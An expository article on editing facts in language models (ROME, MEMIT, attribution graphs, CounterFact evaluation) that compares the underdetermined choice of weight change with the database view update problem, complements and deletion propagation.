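# Editing a Language Model Through Its Features or Fact Graph: When a Request Does Not Determine the Weight Change

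## How facts in a language model are read out and edited

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the practice of changing selected facts in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Facts go out of date, models contain mistakes, and retraining a large model for every correction costs far too much. An edit request usually looks simple, such as "make the capital of France Lyon". To test this edit, one gives the model the prompt "The capital of France is" and checks whether "Lyon" comes next.

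The request specifies only that next word. It doesn't specify where the French president now works, what Paris has become, or how to change the very large collection of numbers that makes up the model. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, observe that most editing algorithms receive a single input with a single desired output, which leaves the problem "underdefined". For example, if Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. It is therefore unclear which world the user has in mind. Even if everyone agreed on the world, it would still be unclear how to set the model's numbers, because many different settings could produce the same answers about it.

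### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. GPT-2 XL, an old and small model still used for experiments in much of the editing literature, has about 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers that run one after another. For each token in a prompt, each layer produces an activation, a temporary list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the prompt. The difference between weights and activations matters a lot for editing, because overwriting an activation during a single run leaves the model itself unchanged.

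Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, processes each position separately. It holds about two thirds of a typical model's weights (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*), and most editing methods make their changes there.

Model-editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit changes the object and keeps the subject and relation. Joining triples at their shared subjects and objects makes a fact graph, in which France is linked to Paris and Paris to the Seine. Triples are a convenient way to write down what the model answers, but nothing inside the model has to have this structure.

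Still, there is some reason to think of a feed-forward layer as a store for looking things up. The layer has two weight matrices. Geva and colleagues treated each row of the first as a key that responds to certain texts, and the matching row of the second as a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in a time range, or passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's top fragment in at most 3.5% of cases, which is thousands of times better than chance. In the lower layers, the match was close to zero.

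The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each fact has its own row. A typical input activated hundreds of rows in a layer, and for at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every row in it. Editing methods therefore use "key" and "value" more loosely. From here on, a key is the whole input vector that a layer uses to identify a subject, and a value is the whole output vector that the layer returns for that subject.

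### Locate, then edit

The best-known family of editing methods first looks for where the model recalls a fact, then changes weights there. This pattern comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method called ROME.

Causal tracing tests which activations matter to a model's recall of a fact by running the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenter records all the activations. In the second, the experimenter adds noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run repeats the noise but restores one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation matters to the prediction. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer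 by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward parts of the model.

Tracing locates a fact less exactly than the word "locate" suggests. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single feed-forward part, almost nothing happened, and they had to restore ten neighbouring layers together to get a clear signal. They conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If they are right, a request to edit the capital of France could be carried out in any of several layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later reported surprising differences between where tracing places a fact and where editing works.

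The second half has three steps, and the France example shows them well enough:

1. Find the key. Run the model on a few short texts that end in "France", take the activation inside the chosen feed-forward layer at that last token, and average.
2. Find the new value. Search by gradient descent for an output vector that, put in place of the layer's own, makes the model continue with "Lyon". A penalty keeps the predictions after "France is a" close to what they were, so that France stays a country.
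3. Insert the pair. Change the layer's second matrix so that the key for France now yields the new value, while the outputs for other keys move as little as possible. ROME estimates those other keys from 100,000 activations collected on Wikipedia text.

*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) compares the target found by the search in step 2 to a label in supervised learning. The paper lists locate-then-edit among the major approaches to knowledge editing.

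Every step involves a choice that the user did not make, whether of the layer, the sample texts, the strength of the penalty or the meaning of "as little as possible". On the last choice, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that different objectives give different optimal edits. ROME requires an exact match to the new value. MEMIT, its successor for editing many facts at once, balances the new pairs against the old ones. AlphaEdit gives priority to the old pairs by allowing only changes that preserve them. Given the same Lyon request, the three methods could return different weights.

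The result also depends on whether the edits are made one at a time or all together. In the same work, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits, but batch editing, which solves for all the edits jointly, still worked at 10,000.

### Features and graphs

Locate-then-edit methods start from a fact that someone has already written as a triple. Other researchers try to find out what the model is computing with, which gives people something different to ask to change.

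Neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward layer, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rebuilds the activations from one place in the model using a large stock of components, only a few of which may be active at a time. These components are called features, and a person can often name one by reading the texts that activate it. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that features may be only modestly easier to interpret than the model's ordinary units.

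A transcoder uses the same trick for a different job. It takes in what goes into a feed-forward layer and has to predict what comes out, so it imitates a computation, where a sparse autoencoder only re-describes a state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, put them in place of the model's feed-forward parts, and then drew attribution graphs. An attribution graph belongs to one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its edges give the strength of each node's direct effect on another. (So it is a graph of steps in a computation, and a fact graph is a graph of countries and cities. The two are easy to confuse.)

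An 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph for this prompt had two main routes. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" and raised the probability of sports in general. The other ran from Jordan's name and raised the probability of basketball in particular.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then an Anthropic production model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

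This intervention changed activations during one run but left the weights alone, so the model answers "Austin" again on the next run. To make "Sacramento" the permanent answer, one could change the weights so that the model places Dallas in California, or so that it treats Sacramento as the capital of Texas. Both changes give the requested answer to this prompt. If the prompt asks about Houston instead, the first change should still give "Austin", while the second should give "Sacramento".

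The graphs are limited in what they show. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs agree exactly on the prompt under study, but the mechanism may still differ. The graphs also take the attention pattern as given rather than explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released the software for models with public weights, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

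*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits a fact by using an attribution graph to choose transcoder features tied to it, then changing those features' output vectors. When a later prompt activates a similar group of features, the method adds the resulting difference to the model's activations. This is a practical way to edit a fact without changing the model's own weights, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a weight change.

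### How researchers test an edit

The usual evaluation of an edit has three parts, however the edit is made. Meng and colleagues built a widely used benchmark for this evaluation, CounterFact, which contains 21,919 requests to make a model assert something false. False facts are a harder test than true ones because the model is unlikely to favour them already.

In one item, the requested edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara, the true location, to Glasgow. The edited model passes the success test if it gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara after the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The paraphrase test repeats this with other wordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighbourhood test uses other subjects for which Ankara is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, and the model passes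 if Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow. Other papers call the properties these three tests measure reliability, generalization and locality.

In GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 items, Meng and colleagues recorded these pass rates:

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
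| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The three editing methods score almost the same in the first column because they all made the requested edit. They differ in the other two columns, and plain fine-tuning also changed a large share of the neighbouring facts.

The choice of neighbours also affects whether a benchmark detects damage. An older benchmark, zsRE, checks one unrelated fact drawn at random. Every method scored between 23% and 25% on it, about the same as the unedited model, so the damage didn't show. Ten neighbours per item are better, but still a small sample. They are also a different set from the Wikipedia activations that ROME tries to hold steady. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) focuses on this part of the evaluation.

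The three tests leave many effects of an edit unmeasured. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits facts in only one direction, so changing the model's answer to "The capital of France is" may not change its answer to "Lyon is the capital of". After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The request did not include this claim, and the three scores don't show whether it is a reasonable consequence of the edit or damage.

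### The comparison with databases

Database researchers met a version of this difficulty in the 1970s and named it the view update problem. Suppose a company stores two tables, one listing each employee's department and one listing each department's head. The software uses them to compute a list of employees and their bosses. The tables are the base state, meaning all the stored data, and the list is a view, meaning something computed from the base state for a user to read. Suppose a user asks for Ann's boss to be Bo. This is an edit request on the view. The software can carry it out only by changing the tables, and such a change is called a translation of the request. It could move Ann to the department Bo heads, or it could make Bo the head of Ann's department, which would also give all her colleagues a new boss. In a language model, the weights are the base state and the answers to a set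 of prompts are a view. Features and attribution graphs are a less certain fit, because they depend on a transcoder, which is itself an approximation with its own weights.

*On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) contrasts the explicit, versioned updates of a database with knowledge spread over a model's parameters, and asks whether an edit can be undone. The ICLR blog post *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that a network has "no specific spot" for a fact like the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. This is a fair objection to treating the weights as a table of facts. It weakens the comparison with database views less, because that comparison requires only that the weights determine the answers, however complicated the relationship.

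The comparison raises three questions: when a request leaves the weight change undetermined, what else changes when someone carries out the request, and whether either can be predicted before editing the weights.

The database theory, the editing methods and the benchmark results showing where those methods fail are all established, but no published work appears to apply the conditions of the view update problem to the weights of a language model. Any claim about models below that rests on database theory and has no citation is an original derivation, and it deserves less confidence than a published theorem or a measured result.

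## When a change to a view can be carried out in no way, one way or many

*Update Semantics of Relational Views* (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981) formalized the view update problem, and later work still starts from that formalization. Its running example has the same two tables as the company above, one for employees' departments and one for departments' managers. The tables must satisfy three integrity constraints (rules that hold in every stored state). An employee has only one department, a department has only one manager, and both tables list the same departments, so every department must have a manager and at least one employee.

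One of their views is the list of who works for whom, which leaves out the departments. Take a very small company, in which Ann works in Sales under Max, and Cal and Dee work in Design under Bo. The request is again for Ann's boss to be Bo, this time with everyone else's boss unchanged. The two ways to do it look like this:

| | Departments | Managers | What the view shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Ann: Sales; Cal, Dee: Design | Sales: Max; Design: Bo | Ann–Max, Cal–Bo, Dee–Bo |
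| Move Ann | Ann, Cal, Dee: Design | Design: Bo | Ann–Bo, Cal–Bo, Dee–Bo |
| Change the manager of Sales | Ann: Sales; Cal, Dee: Design | Sales: Bo; Design: Bo | Ann–Bo, Cal–Bo, Dee–Bo |

If Ann moves to Design, Sales has no employees left, so the department has to be deleted, which also removes Max from the database. If Bo takes over Sales instead, Ann stays there. The user sees the same three rows either way, and the difference shows only after a later change. If Fay then replaces Bo as manager of Design, Ann works for Fay if she moved and still works for Bo if she didn't.

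More than two base states produce the view the user asked for. If Sales and Design are the only department names allowed, each of the three employees can be in either one, provided Bo manages every department that has someone in it. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 base states, six of which move Cal or Dee unnecessarily.

Changing the manager works only because Ann has no colleagues in Sales. In this theory, a request specifies the whole new view, including the rows that should stay the same. A request to edit a model usually specifies much less.

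### What counts as a translation

Write *s* for the base state, *f* for the view, *u* for the change that the user wants in the view, and *T* for a change to the base. Bancilhon and Spyratos call *T* a translation of *u* if it meets two conditions in every base state:

1. It is consistent: *f*(*T*(*s*)) = *u*(*f*(*s*)). Changing the base and then computing the view gives the same result as making the requested change on the view directly.
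2. It is acceptable: if *u*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), then *T*(*s*) = *s*. When the request makes no difference to the view, the base stays as it was.

Their example of a change that meets the first condition but fails the second uses a different view, which lists only departments and their managers. For the small company, the request is to replace Max with Wes as manager of Design. Max doesn't manage Design, so the view stays the same. Suppose the software translates the request as "replace Max with Wes as manager of Design, and hire one more employee in every department". The view is still correct because it doesn't list employees, but the company has hired people in response to a request that didn't change the view.

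Programming language researchers use the same two conditions for programs that keep a source and a view of it synchronized. *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (Asano, Hidaka and colleagues, 2018) identifies consistency with the PutGet law, which requires that reading a view after writing it back returns what was written. It identifies acceptability with the GetPut law, which requires that writing back an unchanged view leaves the source unchanged.

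The second condition does not rule out unrequested changes to the source. Suppose the instruction becomes "replace Max with Wes as manager of Design and, if that changes anything, hire one more employee in every department". This passes both conditions, since it does nothing whenever the view stays the same, but it hires people nobody asked for. *Update XML Views* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2011) calls this an over-update, meaning that it changes source data irrelevant to the view, while the view itself comes out exactly as requested. The paper contrasts this with a view side effect, where something else in the view changes too, and calls a translation precise only if it avoids both.

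### Requests with no translation, or exactly one

Some requests to change a view have no translation into a change to the tables. The clearest example in the small company is a request to add the row Ann–Bo and keep Ann–Max. Ann can have only one department, and that department can have only one manager, so the tables cannot give her two bosses.

A user could perhaps guess that rule from the view, where everyone has one boss. Other constraints are harder to guess. For example, the company might also have rules that nobody manages more than one department and that no department has more than two employees. The original request, for Ann to work for Bo, would then fail too, because Bo would need three people in a single department. The request would still look fine to the user, since the view doesn't show departments.

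The general condition is simple to state. Franconi and Guagliardo (2012), in *On the Translatability of View Updates*, note that a translation can exist only if some permitted base state produces the updated view. (Bancilhon and Spyratos avoid the issue by defining view updates so that they always lead to such a view.)

At the other extreme, if no two base states produce the same view, a request has at most one translation, as Franconi and Guagliardo (2012) explain in *The View Update Problem Revisited*. The employee view would meet this condition if it kept the department column. The user would then have to ask for either "Ann, Design, Bo" or "Ann, Sales, Bo", and each request would have one translation. Someone would still have to choose between moving Ann and changing her manager, but the choice would be part of the request.

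Most useful views leave something out, so the remaining case, several translations, is the usual one.

### Refusing to choose

One response is to carry out a request only when there is exactly one correct way to do it. Dayal and Bernstein (1978), in *On the Updatability of Relational Views*, required that exactly one base change meet their criteria for a correct translation. Under this rule, the software rejects the request about Ann, and somebody has to say which change they meant.

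The software never chooses arbitrarily between translations, but it rejects most requests. Dayal and Bernstein's theorems allow view updates in very few situations, "fewer, in fact, than intuition might suggest". Some of the rejections are also hard to defend. Suppose the company hires Eve to work for Fay, who doesn't manage a department yet. The database needs a new department, and any unused name will do, so there are as many translations as unused names. The user may not care what the department is called, but the update is rejected because its translation isn't unique.

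In a passage that Bancilhon and Spyratos quote, Dayal and Bernstein themselves write of the uniqueness criterion that "we do not feel comfortable with this choice". They add that they could find nothing more attractive, and attribute its weaknesses to gaps in the understanding of what an update means. Bancilhon and Spyratos thought uniqueness was probably the best rule for someone who knows only how the view is defined. They proposed asking for more information, namely a second view to hold fixed (a complement).

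### Choosing the smallest change

The other common response is to pick the translation that changes the least. Keller's *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* (1986) describes the aim as a new database state "as close as possible" to the old one, "under some measure", so the choice of translation depends heavily on the measure.

One way to choose between the translations is to prefer the one that inserts and deletes fewer rows. Giving Sales to Bo takes two changes: delete Sales–Max and insert Sales–Bo. Moving Ann takes three: delete Ann–Sales, insert Ann–Design, and delete Sales–Max because the department is now empty. The change of manager is therefore preferred, but only because of the rule against empty departments. Without that rule, each translation takes two changes, and counting gives no reason to prefer either. The choice thus depends on a rule that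 seems to have no bearing on whether Ann changed jobs.

A more cautious measure compares the sets of changes and rejects a translation only if another one makes a proper subset of its changes. This rejects six of the eight base states above, because each of those six gives Sales to Bo and also moves people around. The two translations in the table remain, since neither set of changes contains the other. The measure therefore removes pointless changes but leaves open the choice between the two readings that a person would want to choose between.

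Hegner (2008), in *Information-Based Distance Measures and the Canonical Reflection of View Updates*, gives a case where the translation with the fewest row changes is arguably the wrong one. In an office version of the example, one table lists each employee's department and room, another lists each room's floor, and the view hides the rooms. A user adds Eve. Putting her in an existing room, which she would share, takes one new row, while giving her a new room takes two. Hegner prefers the new room because sharing adds a fact that the request didn't mention. The best translation, in this approach, is one that adds the least information and, among those, has no unnecessary rows. Under suitable conditions, all the best translations are the same except for the names of the new items, which would also resolve the case of Fay's department.

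This doesn't work for every view. Hegner's counterexample is a view that combines the rows of two tables. A new row in the view could go into either table. Both changes are equally small, and renaming doesn't turn one into the other. Asano and colleagues use the same kind of view and conclude that people should write the update strategy as a program.

Keller also relied on a person to choose the translation, because two views can have much the same structure and still need different translations. In an example about New York managers, deleting a row from the view should delete the underlying row. In an example about a baseball team, it should only change a value in the underlying row so that the row drops out of the view, presumably because someone who leaves the team hasn't left the company. No measure computed from the tables could distinguish these cases. Keller's software therefore asks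 the database administrator a series of questions when the view is set up, and applies the answers to every later request.

### Fewest base changes or fewest side effects

So far "smallest" has meant the smallest change to the base, but a user of the view might care more about what else changes in the view. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) studies both goals when a user deletes a row from a view and the software may change the base only by deleting rows. The software can aim to delete as few base rows as possible or to lose as few other view rows as possible.

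The goals of deleting few base rows and leaving the rest of the view unchanged can conflict. Suppose a view lists which user can read which file. Ann is the only member of a group that can open two folders. Both folders contain the payroll file, and the first also contains the holiday rota. Ann's access to payroll could be removed by taking her out of the group, which deletes one base row, but she would also lose access to the rota. Taking payroll out of both folders deletes two base rows and changes nothing else in the view.

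Model editing has a similar pair of goals, which are to keep the base change small and to avoid side effects. Editors can cap each weight's change for the first and use the neighbourhood test to check the second. The cap did protect more neighbours in the experiment by Meng and colleagues, but the payroll example is a reason not to assume that a small base change has few side effects.

Sometimes every deletion that would carry out a request has a side effect. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) gives an example with a simpler database of users, groups and files. Tom can read file f3 only through group g3, and the request is to remove that access. If Tom leaves the group, he also loses file f1, and if the group loses f3, John loses f3 too. By contrast, the view's row giving Joe access to f1 can be deleted without any side effect. Tom's access to f3 can also be removed without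 a side effect if the software may insert as well as delete. It can take Tom out of g3 and put him in a new group that has access only to f1, which gives exactly the requested view. So "this request has no translation" always means that none of the allowed base changes produces the requested view.

A clean deletion, one that leaves the rest of the view intact, can also be hard to find even when it exists. If a user and a file share *k* groups, cutting the user off from the file means removing either the user or the file from each group. The smallest number of deleted rows is therefore *k*, which is easy to work out, but there are 2^*k* ways to choose those rows. Buneman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a clean deletion exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every database unless P = NP.

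The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a database. Each group stands for a variable, which is true if the deletion removes the user from the group and false if it removes the file. Each clause of the puzzle becomes another row of the view, and that row survives only if at least one of three groups has the value the clause requires, so a deletion without side effects is a solution to the puzzle.

How hard the problem is depends on the operations that define the view. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, projection drops columns, join matches rows across tables, and union pools tables. Buneman and colleagues found the same division for both goals:

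| Operations in the view | Fewest base rows deleted | Is there a deletion with no side effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, projection, union | Polynomial time | Polynomial time; there always is one |
| Selection, join | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Projection and join together | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |
| Join and union together | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

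Most joins in practice, however, follow keys, as when a department determines its manager. For these joins, Buneman and colleagues say that one can check in polynomial time whether a clean deletion exists. The employee view uses such a join.

Later work has identified more precisely which cases can be solved in polynomial time. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) reports that a structural condition called head domination separates the polynomial cases of minimising side effects from the NP-complete ones, and it gives a similar criterion for deleting the fewest base rows. A closely related problem, resilience, is to find the fewest deletions that leave a query with no answer. Researchers conjecture that every resilience problem is either polynomial or NP-complete, and *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) proves this for queries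 over a single two-column table. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, give a single algorithm that handles all the known variants and runs in polynomial time in every case already known to allow it.

### The same problem in causal inference

People also ask for changes to summaries outside databases. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines start from a hypothetical study which finds that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. In the example, total cholesterol has two parts: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Low-cholesterol diets differ in how much they change each part, so experiments with different diets get different results, and researchers who don't know about the two parts can't see why.

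In the worked example, HDL and LDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. The rate in the whole population, calculated from the figures given, is about 48%, so "set total cholesterol to medium" can either lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%. In database terms, the levels of HDL and LDL are the base state, the total is a view, and the request has two translations.

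Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease. The request still has two translations, but the choice between them now matters only for another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it's low. An effect is called determinate if it is the same however the change is made, and a single manipulation can have a determinate effect on one thing and not on another.

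Two different weight changes can both make a model name Lyon as the capital of France. The two edited models may then give the same answer about which language people speak there but different answers about where the president works. Whether it matters that the request allows both changes depends on which of these questions someone is going to ask.

When the risk of heart disease at a medium total cholesterol could be either 10% or 80%, depending on the underlying levels, Spirtes and Scheines consider giving the whole range, putting prior probabilities on those levels, or answering "can't tell". They call it misleading to give one of the two numbers without a warning that there are others. A randomised trial of total cholesterol would give one number without that warning, because its data would contain no sign that the result depended on how the experimenters changed the total.

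## Fixing the meaning of a change by saying what must stay the same

The instruction "Set total cholesterol to medium" stops being ambiguous if the experimenter adds "and leave HDL as it is". HDL and total cholesterol together determine LDL, so the result for each person is definite.

Bancilhon and Spyratos built their solution to the view update problem on the same idea. Besides the view that the user edits, someone names a second view, the complement, which every edit must leave unchanged. (The protected set in model editing has a similar purpose, though nothing guarantees that it is a complement.)

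### What makes a second view a complement

The second view *g* is a complement of the view *f* if no two different base states *s* give the same pair (*f*(*s*), *g*(*s*)). An equivalent test, often easier to apply, is that any two different base states with the same value under *f* must have different values under *g*.

In the small company, *f* is the list of employees and their bosses. The table of employees' departments is a complement of this list because every department has at least one employee, so the two together show who manages each department.

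The table of managers is not a complement, because one person may manage two departments. If Bo manages both Sales and Design and all three employees work for Bo, the list and the table of managers don't show who works where, and six of the eight base states counted earlier fit them both. The table would become a complement if the company barred anyone from managing more than one department.

A complement may also repeat information that the view already shows, as the departments table does with the employees' names. Even the whole database is a complement of any view. Lechtenbörger and Vossen call this case trivial in *On the Computation of Relational View Complements*. It is useless as a policy because keeping the whole database unchanged rules out every change.

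### One cost cut, three databases

A shop example shows most clearly that the choice of complement matters. Bancilhon and Spyratos describe a table that lists each product's cost, sale price, profit and profit rate. The profit is the sale price minus the cost, the profit rate is the profit divided by the cost, and the sale price may not be lower than the cost. The user sees only products and costs, and asks to cut every cost by 10%.

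Once someone knows a product's cost, any one of the other three numbers is enough to calculate the remaining two. This gives three complements: products with their sale prices, products with their profits, and products with their profit rates. Bancilhon and Spyratos say only which numbers go up or down, so take a product that costs 100 and sells for 150:

| | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
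|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Hold the sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 66.7% |
| Hold the profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 55.6% |
| Hold the profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

All three results carry out the request exactly. A user who sees only costs can't tell them apart, but a customer would see a price of 150, 140 or 135. A real shop might want any of these results, so none is a mistake that a better rule would have caught.

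Each complement therefore amounts to an update policy. (Bancilhon and Spyratos also prove a converse, that every policy whose edits users can combine and undo holds some complement constant.)

### When a request is translatable

Suppose someone has chosen a complement *g*, and a request *u* changes the view from *f*(*s*) to *u*(*f*(*s*)). The new base state *s′* has to satisfy two equations:

- *f*(*s′*) = *u*(*f*(*s*)), so the view shows what the user asked for.
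- *g*(*s′*) = *g*(*s*), so the complement stays the same.

Bancilhon and Spyratos call the request translatable under *g* if such an *s′* exists for every base state *s*. Each *s* has at most one *s′*, because no two base states have the same view and complement. They prove that mapping each *s* to its *s′* is a translation in the full sense, and that no other translation leaves *g* unchanged.

A request that Dayal and Bernstein would have rejected for having several translations can now be accepted, because only one of those translations leaves the complement unchanged.

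There may also be no change that satisfies the request and keeps the chosen quantity the same. Suppose the supplier raises the product's cost by 60%, from 100 to 160. The shop can't keep the sale price at 150, because that is now below the cost. It can keep the profit at 50 by charging 210, or the profit rate at 50% by charging 240. The request can therefore be translated under two of the complements but not the third.

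The words "for every base state" in the definition protect the user. Suppose the company holds its departments table constant and we read each request as applying only to the current list. The list shows that nobody except Ann works for Max, so she must be alone in her department. Bo can therefore take over the department, and Ann will then work for Bo.

By contrast, a request for Cal to work for Max while Dee stays with Bo fails, because Cal and Dee share a department, which can't have two managers. If they worked in two departments that Bo managed, the request would succeed. The list would look the same in both cases, so a user who sees only the list couldn't predict the outcome. Under the definition, the request isn't translatable in either case. Hegner requires that in any extension of the method, too, whether an update is allowed must depend only on what the view shows.

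Hegner calls the method the "gold standard" because it avoids all the known update anomalies, but also finds it quite conservative. In one of Hegner's examples, with names filled in here, a table lists employees, departments and projects, and everyone in a department works on all of its projects. The view hides the projects, and the complement lists each department's projects. A user can add Eve to an existing department, where she gets its projects, but not to a new one, because her row needs a project and any project would add a row to the complement.

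### Why a partial view has no policy of its own

Ideally, each view would have one best complement, containing exactly what the view leaves out. One view is smaller than another if it can be computed from the other but not the other way round, and a complement is minimal if no other complement is smaller. Bancilhon and Spyratos show that replacing a complement with a smaller one keeps every translatable request translatable, with the same result, and may make others translatable.

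By their Theorem 4.4, a view has a unique minimal complement only if it shows the whole database or none of it. In the first case the complement can be empty, and in the second it must be the whole database. Any other view has either no minimal complement or more than one.

*Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (Brennan, 2022) illustrates the proof with a tiny database of one table, which can contain row a, row b, both or neither. The view shows only whether a is there. The obvious complement shows whether b is there.

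The proof builds a rival complement. The view already distinguishes the state with only a from the state with only b, so a complement doesn't have to. The proof therefore gives both states the same new value and leaves the values of the other two states unchanged. The result is still a complement, but it no longer shows whether b is there. In this example, the empty table and the full table can also share a value, which gives a simpler rival that shows only whether the number of rows is odd.

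| Base state | View: is a there? | First complement: is b there? | Rival: is the number of rows odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No | No |
| Only a | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only b | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |

The view and either complement give four different pairs, so both complements pass the test. Neither complement can be computed from the other, and neither can be made smaller. If a user asks to add a to the empty table, holding the first complement constant gives a table with only a. Holding the rival complement constant gives a table with both rows, because the number of rows has to stay even.

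The general proof needs only three base states: two that look the same through the view, and a third that looks different. Any complement separates the first two, so its value for the third must differ from its value for at least one of them. Giving the third state and that one a shared new value produces a rival complement. The first complement can't be computed from the rival, so any minimal complement that can be is a different one. The argument doesn't depend on tables or rows, so it applies to any set of base states, including all the possible weights of a model.

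A partial view therefore doesn't determine its own update policy. A policy must specify which state with a should correspond to which state without it, but the view's definition determines only which base states look alike.

However, the theorem doesn't show that every request is ambiguous. Suppose the shop sells a single product, a law caps its price at 200, and the request raises its cost from 100 to 200. The sale price can then only be 200, so the request has exactly one translation, even though the view is partial. Yet all three complements would refuse the request, because holding the sale price fixed would leave it at 150, holding the profit fixed would raise it to 250, and holding the profit rate fixed would raise it to 300.

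The shop example is better evidence than the theorem that a real choice exists, because people do set prices in all three ways. The theorem doesn't show that a view has two policies anyone would want, since nobody would choose to keep the number of rows even.

Finding a smallest complement can be hard, even if any smallest one will do. In 1984 Cosmadakis and Papadimitriou studied the case where the view and its complement are each a set of columns from a single table, and proved that finding a complement with the fewest columns is NP-complete. It is easier to find a complement from which no column can be dropped, by starting with all the columns and removing one at a time as long as the rest still form a complement. But the result depends on the order of removal, and may have more columns than the smallest complement.

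Brennan objects to a different part of their work, the conditions for adding a row. Brennan says those conditions allow an insertion only if the visible columns determine the hidden ones. If a view hides employees' Social Security numbers, for example, nobody can use it to add an employee. Brennan would instead store a null, a marker for a missing value, in the hidden column.

### Admitting fewer views

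The rival complement in the tiny database is strange because it can switch back when the table grows. The number of rows is odd when the table contains only a, and even again after b is added. *Unique Complements and Decompositions of Database Schemata* (Hegner, 1994) excludes such views. It requires the database states to be ordered. For tables, one state is usually below another if its rows are a subset of the other's. A view is then admissible only if it never moves down when the base moves up and it sends the lowest base state to its own lowest state.

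Under this restriction, Hegner proves that a view has at most one independent complement. A complement is independent if each of its states can occur together with every state of the view. In the tiny database, "is b there?" meets this condition, and it is the only complement left.

The restriction removes the strange policies but sometimes leaves more than one sensible policy. In the later work that calls constant complements the gold standard, Hegner writes that the choice of complement makes no difference in "most reasonable circumstances". The shop is an exception because its three complements lead to three different sale prices, even though each one only drops columns and so respects the order. The 1994 theorem doesn't cover these complements because they aren't independent of the view: the list of costs and the list of sale prices must contain the same products.

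It is also unclear what order on a language model's weights would play this role. An edit changes the values of the weights without adding or removing rows, so there is no obvious sense in which one setting of the weights contains another.

### Letting the complement shrink

Some sensible policies don't hold any complement constant. Gottlob, Paolini and Zicari (1985), in *Properties and Update Semantics of Consistent Views*, describe a store whose database lists every piece in stock by number. The vendor's view shows only how many unbroken pieces of each product are left. When the vendor sells one, the software has to delete a particular piece, so it deletes the one with the lowest number, which has been in stock the longest.

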